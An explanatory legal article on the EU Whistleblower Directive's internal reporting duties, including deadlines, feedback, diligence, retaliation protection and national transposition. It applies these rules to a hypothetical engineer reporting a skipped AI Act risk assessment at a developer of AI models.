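# The EU Whistleblower Directive's internal-channel duties and their extension to AI Act breaches

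## Internal reporting and the two EU laws involved

The Whistleblower Directive, formally Directive (EU) 2019/1937, protects people from retaliation when they report breaches of EU rules that they come across at work. It also requires member states to make organisations with 50 or more workers run an internal channel, which is a way to report breaches within the organisation and a procedure for handling the reports. Since 2 August 2026 the directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence.

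Suppose an engineer works for a company that develops a large AI model and offers it in Europe. The AI Act requires the company to assess certain risks of the model. Shortly before release, the engineer cannot find the assessment, and the colleagues who should know about it do not. The engineer believes the company skipped it and reports this through the company's internal channel. What must the company do next?

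In outline, the company must confirm receipt of the report within seven days, look into it diligently, and tell the engineer within three months of that confirmation what it is doing about the matter and why. Whether these duties apply here depends on national law and on whether a skipped assessment counts as a breach. The engineer may also prefer to report to someone else.

### Three routes for a report

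The Directive recognises internal reporting, to the organisation itself; external reporting, to an authority that a Member State has designated to receive reports; and public disclosure, for instance through the press or on social media. The engineer may choose between the company and the authority, and may go to the authority without telling the company.

Going public is harder. Article 15 of the Directive protects a person who does so after reporting to an authority, with or without an internal report before that, if no appropriate action followed within the time limits. A report to the company alone does not meet this condition, however badly the company handles it. Without a prior external report, the person needs reasonable grounds to believe one of two things. Either the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage, or an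 external report would bring retaliation or stand little chance of getting the breach dealt with, say because the authority is itself involved. An engineer who rings a newspaper in the second week because the company seems slow would probably have no protection under these rules. (Some countries protect people who talk to the press under separate rules on freedom of expression, and Article 15 leaves those alone.)

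Article 6 sets the conditions for protection, whichever route the engineer takes. The engineer, whom the Directive calls the "reporting person", must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true at the time of reporting and that it fell within the Directive's scope. The engineer must also have used one of the three routes as the Directive requires.

So the test is what the engineer could reasonably believe at the time, even if the facts turn out otherwise. According to the Directive's recitals, the numbered explanations that precede its articles, people do not lose protection because of an honest mistake, and their motives are irrelevant. If the engineer reports partly out of irritation with a manager, and it later emerges that another team had done the assessment, the engineer still qualifies, provided it was reasonable to believe that nobody had. The engineer does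 not need proof. Reasonable suspicions are enough, including suspicions about attempts to conceal breaches and about breaches that have not happened yet but very likely will. Unsubstantiated rumours and information that is already fully public do not qualify.

The Directive also defines "breach" broadly. Article 5 covers unlawful acts and omissions, as well as those that defeat the object or purpose of the rules. A risk assessment rushed through only to have one on file could be a breach, even if the company has formally complied.

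An engineer may have more trouble with the belief that the information falls within the Directive's scope than with the belief that it is true. An unsafe model does not necessarily breach EU law, and engineers are not lawyers. Reasonable grounds are enough for the belief about scope too, but the engineer needs some reason to think that an EU rule is at stake.

Besides employees, the Directive can protect contractors, shareholders, trainees, former workers and job applicants who learned of the breach through work or recruitment. Member States decide whether organisations must accept anonymous reports, but someone who reports anonymously and is later identified has the same protection as other whistleblowers.

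The engineer's main protection is against retaliation, which the Directive requires Member States to prohibit in any form, from dismissal and withheld promotion to a bad reference or an industry-wide blacklist. In court, the engineer has to show that they made a report and suffered a detriment, such as losing their job. The court then presumes that the report led to the detriment, and the employer has to prove that it had duly justified grounds. A confidentiality agreement does not bar a disclosure if the engineer had reasonable grounds to believe it was necessary to reveal the breach, and an employment contract cannot waive these rights. The engineer may gather evidence by reading files outside their normal work, but hacking remains a matter for national criminal law.

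### A directive and a regulation

The two laws in the engineer's case are a regulation and a directive, which take effect differently. Under Article 288 of the *Treaty on the Functioning of the EU*, a regulation is binding in its entirety and directly applicable in every Member State. It needs no national law to bring it into effect, and individuals can rely on it directly in national courts, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database. Under the same article, a directive binds each Member State as to the result but leaves national authorities to choose the form and methods. It needs transposition, the passing of national laws that put it into effect.

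The AI Act is a regulation, so its duty to assess the model's risks binds the engineer's company directly and in the same terms in every Member State. The Whistleblower Directive is addressed to the Member States, and its articles mostly require them to ensure that organisations set up reporting channels, that designated people follow up on reports, and that nobody retaliates. The company's duty to deal with the engineer's report therefore comes from the law that the relevant country passed to implement the directive.

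Member States had until 17 December 2021 to pass those statutes, and until 17 December 2023 to apply the channel duty to private organisations with 50 to 249 workers. Article 25 of the Directive lets them treat reporting persons more favourably than it requires, and forbids them to use the Directive as an excuse for cutting protection they already gave. Because the Directive shows only the minimum that a national act should contain, the act itself has to be read to find out exactly what a company owes an engineer.

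### The dispute over telling the employer first

The original plan did not give whistleblowers a free choice between reporting to the company and reporting to an authority. That choice was the most contested point in the negotiations of 2018 and 2019, and the underlying question was how far an internal channel can be trusted.

The Directive followed a run of scandals that insiders had exposed. In LuxLeaks, two whistleblowers, Antoine Deltour and Raphaël Halet, revealed tax agreements between multinational companies and the Luxembourg authorities. Halet had given journalists confidential documents from his employer, the accounting firm PwC, and received a criminal fine of €1,000. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found that Luxembourg had violated his freedom of expression, but this judgment came more than three years after the Directive.

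The European Commission's *Strengthening whistleblower protection at EU level* (April 2018) cited LuxLeaks, the Panama Papers, the Dieselgate emissions affair and Cambridge Analytica. It also drew on a 2016 survey of more than 10,000 workers in 13 countries. A third of them had observed misconduct, 59% of those had reported it, and 36% of those who reported it said they had suffered retaliation. Industry funded the survey, which if anything makes the retaliation figure harder to dismiss.

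On the same day, 23 April 2018, the Commission published its draft law, the *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018). The draft generally required people to report inside the organisation first, then to an authority, and to the public only as a last resort. The Commission's reasons were that information should reach the people who can fix a problem early, and that employers should not suffer unjustified damage to their reputation.

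There were fairly broad exceptions. According to Commission official Georgia Georgiadou in *The European Commission's Proposal for Strengthening Whistleblower Protection* (2018), a person could go straight to the authorities if no internal channel existed, if the channel had failed, or if the person could not reasonably expect it to work, for instance because senior management might be implicated or evidence might disappear.

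Employers thought the exceptions went too far. The business federation BusinessEurope, in *The EU proposal on whistleblower protection* (2018), agreed that internal reporting had to come first and wanted external reports considered only where a company had, without valid reasons, failed to act. It feared that unfounded or irrelevant disclosures could do disastrous harm to a company, and that sensitive information could reach competitors. Most governments also wanted a fixed order. A Council of the European Union note of January 2019, *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, repeated the Commission's two reasons almost word for word in a draft recital, but recorded that some delegations still had reservations.

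The European Parliament wanted whistleblowers to be free to report first to either their employer or an authority, and to go public as a second step. According to Agence Europe's *Whistleblowers, Virginie Rozière chastises the Council's position*, Parliament's lead negotiator, Virginie Rozière, asked how forcing people to report within their own company could be compatible with protecting them from reprisals, and called the governments' position "total hypocrisy". Rozière said France and Germany held most firmly to the fixed order, while Ireland, Belgium and several others were close to Parliament's position.

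Nearly 70 organisations took Parliament's side in an open letter, Transparency International EU's *Making whistleblowing work for Europe* (2019). They argued that compulsory internal reporting would keep information from the authorities whose job is to act on it, and would make some responsible reports to those authorities illegal. They also called the exceptions risky and uncertain. This seems their strongest point, because an employee would have had to judge in advance whether an exception applied and would have found out only in court whether that judgment was right. The signatories also held that employers take internal reports more seriously when staff can lawfully go elsewhere. Social Europe's *Whistleblowers directive still needs to change* added that requiring staff to report internally first gives an accused organisation time to destroy evidence.

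In a letter published by the European Federation of Journalists in *European whistleblowers call for a better directive* (2019), Deltour, Halet and three other whistleblowers wrote that they were heard only by going outside the organisations where they worked. Their testimony is powerful, but it is weak evidence of how often internal reporting fails, because people whose employers quietly fixed the problem do not become well-known whistleblowers or get asked to sign such letters.

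The Directive's recitals refer to empirical studies showing that most whistleblowers report internally, and both sides could accept that most people start there. If so, requiring people to report internally first would have changed little for the majority and would have mainly affected the minority with a reason to avoid their employer.

Parliament largely prevailed in the deal that negotiators reached on 11 March 2019. Under the terms set out in a Council of the European Union note of 14 March 2019, Member States would encourage people to report internally first, but nobody would lose protection by going directly to an authority. According to Wahl (2019), in *EP and Council Agree on Directive Protecting Whistleblowers*, Parliament pushed through its flexible approach against a majority of Member States. Parliament approved the text on 16 April 2019 by 591 votes to 29, with 33 abstentions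 (European Parliament, *Adoption by the co-legislators of the proposal on the protection of persons*).

Articles 7 and 10 of the Directive contain the compromise. Article 7 requires Member States to encourage internal reporting before external reporting, where the organisation can deal with the breach effectively and the reporting person sees no risk of retaliation. Article 10 allows people to report externally either after reporting internally or directly. The law therefore recommends the company's channel to the engineer only if both conditions are met, and the second depends on the engineer's own view of the risk. A company that wants to hear about a skipped assessment before an authority does needs a channel that its staff would choose to use.

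The Directive only partly resolved one of the campaigners' concerns, which was about people who simply tell their manager, as many engineers would do first. Article 5 defines internal reporting broadly, as any oral or written communication of information on breaches within the organisation. Article 6, however, ties protection to reporting "in accordance with Article 7", which concerns the dedicated channels. The text can be read either way on whether telling a manager is protected, so a cautious engineer would follow up the conversation with a report through the dedicated channel.

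### The AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI partly by what people use it for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk for AI systems, from banned practices such as social scoring, through high-risk uses such as software that sorts job applications, to systems with minimal or no risk. The engineer's case falls under a different part of the Act, which covers general-purpose AI models. These models, such as the ones behind the major chatbots, can perform a wide range of tasks and be used in many different systems. A model's provider is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The most capable of these models carry what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning large-scale risks specific to such models. Their providers have extra duties,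 and the engineer believes the company ignored one of them, the duty to assess those risks.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises model providers, so the authority best placed to act on the engineer's report may be an EU body rather than a national one. Under Article 6 of the Directive, people who report to EU bodies qualify for protection on the same terms as people who report to national authorities. An online whistleblower tool for the AI Act already takes reports about model providers, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

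The AI Act uses the Directive's whistleblowing rules instead of setting out its own code. Under Article 87, Directive (EU) 2019/1937 "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to "the protection of persons reporting such infringements". The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces this sentence in *Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*.

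## 2019: what the Directive requires of an internal channel

Article 87 borrows its rules from the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), and most of those that matter to the engineer's company are in four articles: Articles 8 and 9 on the channel and its procedures, Article 16 on confidentiality and Article 18 on records. These articles apply to companies of every kind and contain nothing specific to AI. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)269* (2024) reports that most Member States wrongly transposed some part of Article 9 into national law, such as the duty to follow up diligently or the time limit for acknowledging a report.

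### Who must have a channel, and who may use it

The threshold of 50 workers in Article 8 applies to each private legal entity, whatever its business. Commission officials told national experts in November 2021 that a "legal entity" is an organisation with its own legal personality, according to the European Commission's *Minutes of the sixth meeting of the Commission expert group* (2021). A subsidiary that is its own company is therefore a separate entity from its parent, although some governments and the Commission came to disagree over whether one channel could serve a whole group. The Directive does not specify how or when to count workers. The officials referred governments to the EU's non-binding 2003 recommendation on small and medium-sized enterprises.

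Some smaller organisations also need a channel. The 50-worker threshold does not apply to businesses covered by certain EU laws, including those on financial services, so a ten-person investment firm may need one. A government may also extend the duty to private companies with fewer than 50 workers after assessing the risks of their activities, in particular to the environment and public health. It must then give the Commission its reasons and criteria. The words "in particular" leave room for other risks, so a government could presumably extend the duty to a 30-person developer of AI models if its assessment supported that. Public bodies need a channel whatever their size, unless their Member State chooses to exempt small municipalities and other public entities with fewer than 50 workers. People at a private company without a channel can report to an authority and have the same protection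 as anyone else.

The company must open its channel to its own workers, including part-time and fixed-term staff. It may also open the channel to self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees, former workers and the staff of its suppliers, but the Directive does not require this. If the engineer's company hires an outside firm to test the model, and a tester there notices that the risk assessment is missing, the Directive protects the tester who reports this. But the company can refuse the tester access to its channel, and the tester would then have to use the testing firm's own channel, if there is one, or go to an authority. The recitals recommend that channels accept reports from a group's agents and suppliers as far as possible. Following this recommendation can help a company hear of problems before the authorities do.

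### Taking in the report

The company chooses whether people report in writing, orally or both. In principle, a letterbox in the corridor, a telephone hotline or a form on the intranet is enough. But authorities' channels must accept both written and oral reports.

The company must also arrange an in-person meeting within a reasonable time if asked. Article 9 mentions the meeting as one form of oral reporting, so a company that accepts only written reports might argue that it doesn't have to arrange meetings. However, the recitals treat a meeting as something that any channel should offer, so refusing one would be risky.

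The channel's design must protect the confidentiality of the reporting person's identity and that of anyone else mentioned in the report, and must prevent access by unauthorised staff. The Directive does not prescribe a technology, but a shared human-resources mailbox that several managers can open would plainly fail, and a web form whose entries any IT administrator can read probably would too.

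Article 16 adds a continuing duty of confidentiality. Without the engineer's explicit consent, the company may not reveal the engineer's identity to anyone except the staff authorised to receive or follow up on reports. The ban also covers any detail from which someone could work out who made the report, and such details are easy to reveal by accident. If only four people could open the folder where the risk assessment should have been, an investigator who asks the release manager why "somebody" could not find it has almost named the engineer. It would be safer to ask for the assessment as part of a wider check of release documents, or to get the engineer's consent first.

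The only exception is that the company may disclose the engineer's identity where EU or national law obliges it to, in an investigation by a national authority or in court proceedings, and only as far as is necessary and proportionate. This does not cover internal investigations. The company must tell the engineer before disclosing it, unless the warning would jeopardise the investigation or the proceedings.

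Article 22 guarantees the people accused in a report the presumption of innocence, a hearing and access to their file. These rights can conflict with the engineer's anonymity. For instance, the release manager might use data protection law to request a copy of everything the company holds about them, to try to find out who complained. The recitals call on Member States to restrict data protection rights where necessary to stop such attempts. NEIWA (2026), the network of European integrity and whistleblowing authorities, collected comments from its members for the Commission's review of the Directive. One comment was that it is unclear whether the Article 22 rights apply before a case reaches court.

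Article 18 requires the company to keep a record of every report for no longer than is necessary and proportionate, but sets no fixed time limit. If the engineer reports on a recorded telephone line, the company may, with the engineer's consent, keep the recording or a full transcript. If the call is not recorded, the company may write minutes. If the engineer reports in a meeting, the company must, again with consent, keep a complete and accurate record, either as a recording or as minutes. Staff must let the engineer check, correct and sign any transcript or minutes.

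Article 18 covers records of the reports and does not expressly require a record of what the company did about them. The recitals add that every report should be retrievable and usable as evidence in enforcement. To prove that it met its other duties, a company needs a case register that contains the reports and the dates and steps of their handling.

The company must also tell people, clearly and accessibly, how to report to the authorities and, where relevant, to EU bodies. This duty follows from the 2019 compromise, which allows people to bypass the company. The recitals suggest putting the information on the company's website, in a visible place on its premises and in ethics training. An intranet page that describes the company's hotline but mentions no authority does not meet the requirement.

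### The person who handles it

The company must designate an impartial person or department to follow up on reports, stay in contact with the reporting person, ask for more information where necessary and give feedback. The same person may receive the reports and follow up on them.

The Directive does not define "impartial". Its recitals state that the function should ensure independence and the absence of conflicts of interest. In smaller organisations, they allow an officer with another job to take it on, such as a head of compliance or human resources, a legal or privacy officer, a finance chief or a board member. These are senior people, often close to the decisions that staff complain about. If the engineer's company gave the task to its chief legal officer, and that officer had approved the model's release without seeing a risk assessment, the engineer's report would go to someone it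 implicates.

Members of NEIWA asked for a definition with two parts. People who handle reports should have no close personal ties to management, and nobody should handle a report about a matter or a person they are connected with. A company can adopt the second rule on its own by naming a deputy to take over in such cases. NEIWA's members also noted that people who handle reports have no specific protection, although an employer may well resent a compliance officer who takes a complaint seriously.

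If someone at an authority who does not normally handle reports receives one, Article 12 requires them to forward it promptly and unchanged, and forbids them to reveal who is involved. The Directive has no such rule for companies, which leaves another gap. If the engineer's manager hears about the missing assessment over lunch, the manager has no express duty to pass it on to the designated person.

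Companies may hire outsiders to run the channel. The recitals mention providers of reporting platforms, external lawyers, auditors and trade union or employee representatives, and the requirements of Article 9 apply to them too. In the 2021 meeting, European Commission officials said that an outside provider may receive and acknowledge reports, investigate them if it offers that service, and pass on feedback, but that the company itself decides on the follow-up and remains responsible for addressing any breach. The contract must guarantee independence and confidentiality, and if someone breaks these guarantees, the company and the provider share responsibility. The officials thought it would be best for whistleblowers if they could sue either or both, but left that to national law.

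Companies with 50 to 249 workers may also pool resources to receive and investigate reports. Each company must still keep the report confidential, give feedback and deal with the breach.

### The two time limits

The company has seven days from receiving a report to acknowledge it, and three months from the acknowledgment to give feedback. If it sends no acknowledgment, the three months start when the seven days end.

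The Council of the European Communities' *Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71* (1971) sets EU law's general rules for counting such periods. The day of the event does not count. A period in days ends at midnight on its last day, and a period in months ends at midnight on the same date of the month as the event that started it. Weekends and public holidays count, but a period whose last day falls on one of them runs until the end of the next working day. The regulation mentions only acts of the Council and the Commission, since Parliament did not yet pass laws jointly with the Council in 1971. A national whistleblowing act may have its own counting rules, so a company should check those before relying on the last day.

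Suppose the engineer's report arrives on Monday 7 September 2026. Counting starts the next day, so the company has until the end of Monday 14 September to acknowledge the report. If it acknowledges the report on Wednesday 9 September, feedback is due by the end of Wednesday 9 December. If it never acknowledges the report, the three months run from the end of 14 September, and feedback is due by the end of Monday 14 December.

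| Company acknowledges on | Feedback due by the end of |
|---|---|
| Monday 7 September | Monday 7 December |
| Wednesday 9 September | Wednesday 9 December |
| Monday 14 September (last day allowed) | Monday 14 December |
| Never | Monday 14 December |

Weekends and short months can move these deadlines slightly. If a report arrives on Saturday 5 September 2026, the seventh day is Saturday 12 September, so the company has until Monday 14 September to acknowledge it. If the company acknowledges a report on 30 November, the three months for feedback end on 28 February 2027, because February has no 30th. That day is a Sunday, so feedback is due by Monday 1 March.

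The fallback rule stops a company from postponing feedback indefinitely by never acknowledging the report, but it does not penalise the company for staying silent. A company that never acknowledges the engineer's September report has five days longer to give feedback than one that acknowledges it on the 9th.

The rule is also unclear about late acknowledgments. If the company writes to the engineer on 30 September, sixteen days late, a literal reading gives it three months from that date, until 30 December, which would reward it for the delay. The better reading is probably that the deadline remains 14 December, because no acknowledgment had been sent when the seven days ended.

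The Directive requires feedback within a reasonable time, up to a maximum of three months. A company can usually find out in a day or two whether a risk assessment exists. If it plans to release the model on 1 October and does not answer the engineer until 9 December, it has met the three-month limit but may still have taken unreasonably long.

The Directive gives authorities several options that companies don't have. Authorities may take six months to give feedback in duly justified cases. They need not acknowledge a report if the reporting person asked them not to, or if they reasonably believe that acknowledging it would endanger that person's anonymity. National law may also let them close clearly minor cases and repetitive reports without further work. Members of NEIWA objected that companies can't close repetitive reports in the same way, because some people deliberately swamp a company's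 designated person with them.

### What counts as feedback

Article 5 defines feedback as telling the reporting person what follow-up action the recipient plans or has taken, and on what grounds. A message that only acknowledges the report or thanks the person for it is therefore not feedback.

The company can give feedback before it has finished its follow-up. According to the recitals, follow-up might mean opening an internal enquiry, referring the matter to an authority, sending a purely personal grievance to another procedure, or closing the case for lack of evidence. The company can report any of these steps as feedback. If it opened an investigation in October that will last until spring, it can meet the December deadline by telling the engineer so and giving its reasons.

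According to the recitals, the company should give the person who reported as much information as the law allows, because people who know what is happening to their report are less likely to send another one or go public. The recitals also allow the company to withhold information that would prejudice the enquiry or affect the rights of the person accused. The company can tell the engineer that it has confirmed the breach and postponed the release, without mentioning that the release manager received a warning.

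Under the recitals, a company that has not yet determined the appropriate follow-up when the three months run out should tell the reporting person this, and what further feedback to expect. If the engineer receives a message on 9 December that says only "We are still looking into your report", that is not enough, because it gives no action, no reason and no indication of when the engineer will hear more. The company could meet the definition of feedback with the review still unfinished by writing that internal audit is checking whether the assessment exists, because two teams gave contradictory answers, and that it will write again by 15 January.

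A third possible message falls between these two: the company says truthfully that it has not yet decided what to do and will decide by a certain date. This satisfies the recital but fits the definition in Article 5 badly, because there is no action yet to describe. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. A court might accept such a message in a complicated case. If the report concerned one missing document, the court would more likely ask why the company had not decided within three months.

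After that, the Directive sets no deadline for further feedback or for completing the investigation, so no legal deadline applies to the second letter that the company promised for 15 January. Under the recitals, the reporting person should in all cases be told about the investigation's progress and outcome. The European Parliament and Council made part of this binding on authorities, which must communicate the final outcome, but Article 9 contains no equivalent duty for companies. An engineer who receives proper feedback in December and then hears nothing for a year can point to little more than a recital and the general duty of diligence.

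### Can a company meet both limits and fix nothing?

A company's software could acknowledge each report within seconds. Eleven weeks later, a compliance officer could write to the engineer that the company had assessed the report, found insufficient evidence and closed the case, even though nobody had looked for the risk assessment. The company would have met both time limits, and the letter would contain an action and a reason.

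The Directive defines follow-up too broadly. The term covers any action to assess the accuracy of the allegations and, where relevant, to address the breach, with examples ranging from prosecution to closing the procedure. Some members of NEIWA told the Commission that almost anything a company does after receiving a report qualifies. They proposed requiring the designated person to review the report and propose remedies for any violation found, and requiring the company to carry out those remedies unless something substantial prevented it. Others observed that the Directive offers little guidance on how to conduct an investigation.

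The main answer to the objection is the word "diligent" in Article 9. The company's duty to follow up diligently is separate from its duty to give feedback, so a punctual letter does not fulfil it. The Directive does not define "diligent", but its definition of follow-up indicates that the company must try to find out whether the allegation is accurate. An officer who closes a case about a missing document without asking anyone for it has not tried to find out, and so has not been diligent on any reading of the word.

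National law can be more explicit about this. The Irish act, as printed in the Irish Statute Book, requires at least an initial assessment of whether there is prima facie evidence of wrongdoing, meaning evidence that would suffice if unrebutted. The designated person must also seek more information from the reporting person if necessary. These requirements are still minimal, but an outsider can check whether the company met them.

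Diligent follow-up also includes addressing the breach where relevant. If the enquiry confirms that nobody assessed the model's risks, recording that result would not be enough. Under the recitals, a channel has not functioned properly if, for example, the internal enquiry confirms a breach and the company takes no appropriate action. The company would in any case remain bound by the AI Act, which requires the assessment whether or not anyone complains.

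So the objection is wrong about what the law requires, but it has more force when it comes to the consequences of not complying. Article 23 obliges Member States to penalise those who hinder reporting, retaliate, bring vexatious proceedings against whistleblowers or reveal their identity. It does not require penalties for companies that have no channel, miss a time limit or follow up carelessly, though Member States may add them. According to NEIWA, many authorities cannot fine an employer even for failing to set up a channel.

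Diligence is also hard to judge from outside. The reporting person can tell from the dates whether the company missed a deadline, but careless follow-up shows only in the file, and they normally see no more of that than the feedback letter. If the company did produce some kind of risk assessment, and the engineer thinks it too superficial to count, a diligent investigator might reasonably side with either of them. The company's duty is to look into the matter properly, and it can do so and still reach a conclusion the engineer thinks is wrong.

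This wording could still change. According to *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection* (Nowers and Terracol, 2026), the Commission is evaluating the Directive and collected views through a questionnaire between January and April 2026.

### When the company misses a limit

If 14 December passes and the engineer has heard nothing, little changes under the Directive itself. The engineer may report to an authority, but could already have done so on 7 September. The silence may help convince the authority that the company is not dealing with the problem, and national law may provide a penalty. The silence does not protect the engineer for going to the press, because Article 15(1)(a) requires an external report first.

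If the engineer reports to a national authority on 15 December, the authority should acknowledge the report within seven days and give feedback by about the middle of March 2027, or the middle of June if it can justify taking six months. The engineer could rely on the authority's inaction only after that deadline, when the model might have been on the market for half a year or more.

A response from the authority may close this route even if it disappoints the engineer. The recitals tie "appropriate" action to objective criteria, namely the authority's obligations to assess whether the allegations are accurate and to put an end to any breach. Investigating and deciding that the breach was clearly minor can be appropriate action, even if the engineer strongly disagrees.

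It is also unclear when someone who reports to the company and the authority on the same day may disclose publicly. Article 15 refers to the company's time limit "or" the authority's, which could be read as allowing disclosure once the earlier one expires. The recitals, however, describe a breach that remains unaddressed despite both reports, which suggests waiting for the authority as well. Waiting is safer for anyone who could lose their job. Nor is it clear whether a report to an EU body such as the AI Office permits later public disclosure in the same way, since the time limits in Article 15 bind companies and national authorities.

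The exceptions in Article 15(1)(b), which allow people to skip both reports, would be hard for the engineer to use. The recitals give harm to a person's physical integrity as an example of an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, and a missing document hardly amounts to that. The engineer would need some reason to think that the model's release was close and that the model itself was dangerous, such as test results suggesting that it gives effective help with weapons. Article 15 itself names the risk of irreversible damage, which would be easier to argue if the company planned to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), since nobody can recall downloaded copies.

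The other exception, for cases in which reporting to an authority would be risky or futile, depends on the facts of the case, such as the likely destruction of evidence. Neither general pessimism about regulators nor the failure of the company's own channel would be enough by itself.

At the 2021 meeting, European Commission officials maintained that governments cannot relax these conditions. In their view, the freedom to treat reporting persons more favourably does not extend to adding grounds for going straight to the public, because Article 15 also protects the interests of employers and of the people accused. They regarded Sweden's constitutional rules on disclosures to the press as a special case that Article 15(2) leaves intact.

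### The protection behind the channel

Few people would use even a well-run channel if their employer could punish them for it. The ban on retaliation in Article 19 covers threats and attempts as well as completed acts. Besides dismissal and demotion, it lists less obvious measures such as ostracism, withheld training and a referral to a psychiatrist. It also protects colleagues who helped the engineer to report, relatives with a work-related connection who could suffer for it, and companies that the engineer owns or works for. Employers can still take decisions that the report did not prompt, such as dismissing the engineer along with everyone else when a whole department closes.

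If the matter goes to court, Article 21 reverses the burden of proof. According to the recitals, the employer then has to show that its measure had no link to the report. The engineer still has to prove that there was a report, and the acknowledgment is the simplest proof that the engineer made one and when. In its 2024 review, the European Commission found that several Member States had weakened the rule, for instance by requiring the employee to produce initial evidence that the measure was retaliation. One Member State applied it for only two years. Courts must also be able to order interim relief within the limits of national law, such as suspending a dismissal while the case is pending. People who suffer retaliation are entitled to full compensation.

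Article 24 bans waiving these rights through an employment contract, a company policy or any other agreement. It expressly includes clauses, common in American employment contracts, that commit employees in advance to private arbitration instead of court. The Directive's protection still applies if the engineer signed such a clause on joining the company, or promises in a severance agreement never to report anything to an authority.

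## 2021 to 2023: national laws and the dispute over group-wide channels

Most countries were late to pass the national laws that make the Directive's rules binding on companies. By the deadline of 17 December 2021, only Malta, Portugal and Sweden had adopted complete laws and notified the Commission of them, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)269* (2024). Eight countries followed in 2022, including France, Ireland and Denmark, and thirteen in 2023, including Germany. Belgium, Estonia and Poland had still not declared their laws complete by 17 December 2023.

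In January 2022 the Commission opened infringement proceedings, its procedure for countries that fail to apply EU law, against the 24 member states that had missed the deadline. In March 2023 it took six of them, including Germany and Poland, to the EU's Court of Justice and asked for financial sanctions.

If the engineer had worked for a private company in Germany and reported a breach in early 2022, no German act would have obliged the company to acknowledge or answer the report, even though the Directive's deadline had passed. When a state is late in implementing a directive, EU law lets people rely on some of the directive's clear provisions against the state, but generally not against a private employer. In November 2021 European Commission officials warned governments that the courts might go further and apply parts of the Directive between companies and their employees, and that a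 government could owe damages to people harmed by its delay.

Private organisations with 50 to 249 workers had two extra years, until 17 December 2023, to set up a channel. Countries could not use this extension to delay protection against retaliation, and it did not cover small financial firms that already needed a channel under older EU rules. The Irish act took effect on 1 January 2023 and the German one on 2 July 2023, and both gave private employers with 50 to 249 workers until the December deadline. France had required a reporting procedure at companies with 50 or more employees since 2018 under Sapin II, an anti-corruption law.

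Some of the new laws also departed from the Directive. The European Commission found in 2024 that several countries required people to report internally first, or let them go straight to an authority only in certain circumstances. The European Parliament had defeated this fixed order in 2019. Several countries also left out breaches that defeat the purpose of a rule without formally violating it. Under such a law, an engineer who reports that a risk assessment was rushed just to have one on file might not be protected. Some laws did not expressly protect people who report to EU institutions, which matters if the AI Office is the right recipient.

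### What the Commission told corporate groups

The sharpest dispute of these years was over corporate groups. Many large groups already ran a single hotline from headquarters, with a specialist team to investigate reports. But Article 8 of the Directive puts the duty to set up an internal channel on each "legal entity", which includes each subsidiary that is large enough.

In June 2021, companies from several countries asked the Commission to accept group-level systems. The European Commission (2021) replied on 29 June that Article 8(3) "leaves no room for interpretation". It said that every entity with 50 or more workers needs its own channel, and that any other reading would be *contra legem*, contrary to the wording of the law. The Commission had already taken this position in a statement of 2 June, according to *Group-wide whistleblowing system* (2021), a commentary on both statements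 by the German law firm Oppenhoff.

The Commission let groups keep their central hotlines. If the engineer works for a subsidiary with 300 workers, the parent can encourage staff to use its hotline, but the subsidiary must also have a channel that can receive and investigate a report without the parent. The engineer chooses which one to use.

A subsidiary with 120 workers has more freedom, because Article 8(6) allows entities with 50 to 249 workers to share resources for receiving and investigating reports. They can share with unrelated companies as well as within a group. The Commission accepted that such a subsidiary could use its parent's investigators, on four conditions:

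- The subsidiary has 50 to 249 workers.
- Its own channel remains available.
- It tells the reporting person clearly that designated people at headquarters may see the report in order to investigate it, and the reporting person can object and have the subsidiary investigate alone.
- The subsidiary itself gives the feedback and takes any other follow-up measures.

Under the third condition in the Commission's letter, the subsidiary must inform the engineer, and the parent can then investigate unless the engineer objects. Oppenhoff described this condition as a requirement of consent, which would be stricter.

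The letter also covered problems that a subsidiary cannot solve by itself. Suppose the engineer's subsidiary tests a model, but the parent decides when to release it. The designated person at the subsidiary should explain that only the parent can fix the problem and ask the engineer to agree to report it to the parent. If the engineer refuses, they can withdraw the report and go to an authority. This procedure applies to subsidiaries of any size.

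Oppenhoff pointed out that the Commission had not considered what happens after a withdrawal. The subsidiary would know of a possible breach but no longer have a report to follow up. It would also have reason to hesitate before asking, since the engineer might respond by going to an authority. The firm suggested that some companies might prefer to investigate locally rather than ask.

### The arguments on both sides

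The Commission's main reason for local channels was closeness to staff. According to Clifford Chance's *Is this the end of group wide whistleblower systems and central investigations* (2021), the Commission's expert group tied the effectiveness of channels to "proximity to the whistleblower". In its June letter, the Commission relied on a public consultation and a study from before the 2018 proposal. These showed that many people had not reported what they knew because they did not know where or how, and that they had no trusted local person to talk to. Central systems were already common then, so the Commission concluded that the existing arrangements did not work well enough.

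Businesses replied that having a channel close to the workplace could deter people from reporting. In *Ansatte skal trygt kunne være whistleblowere* (2021), a letter to Danish politicians, the general counsel of the brewer Carlsberg argued that in many subsidiaries most employees know each other. A worker there may have to report a manager to that manager's close colleague, and the details of the report may reveal who made it. The law firm Morrison Foerster argued in *The European Commission Expert Group's Requirement for Local Hotlines* that a central hotline can be just as accessible as a local one.

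The Commission answered that the Directive already requires confidential channels, and that someone who distrusts local management can report to the parent company or to an authority. The first point is weak, because no software can stop a colleague in an office of 60 people from guessing who wrote a report. The second is better, but it depends on the parent accepting reports from its subsidiaries' staff. According to the recitals, it should, but Article 8(2) only requires an entity to open its channel to its own workers.

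The companies had a good case on expertise. Reports can concern anything from harassment to bribery or breaches of competition law, and Carlsberg doubted that a small subsidiary would have the legal skills to handle an international corruption case. It expected a central team to treat similar cases alike and to be better able to act against a subsidiary's managers or stop them from retaliating. It also feared that groups would miss patterns across subsidiaries without one.

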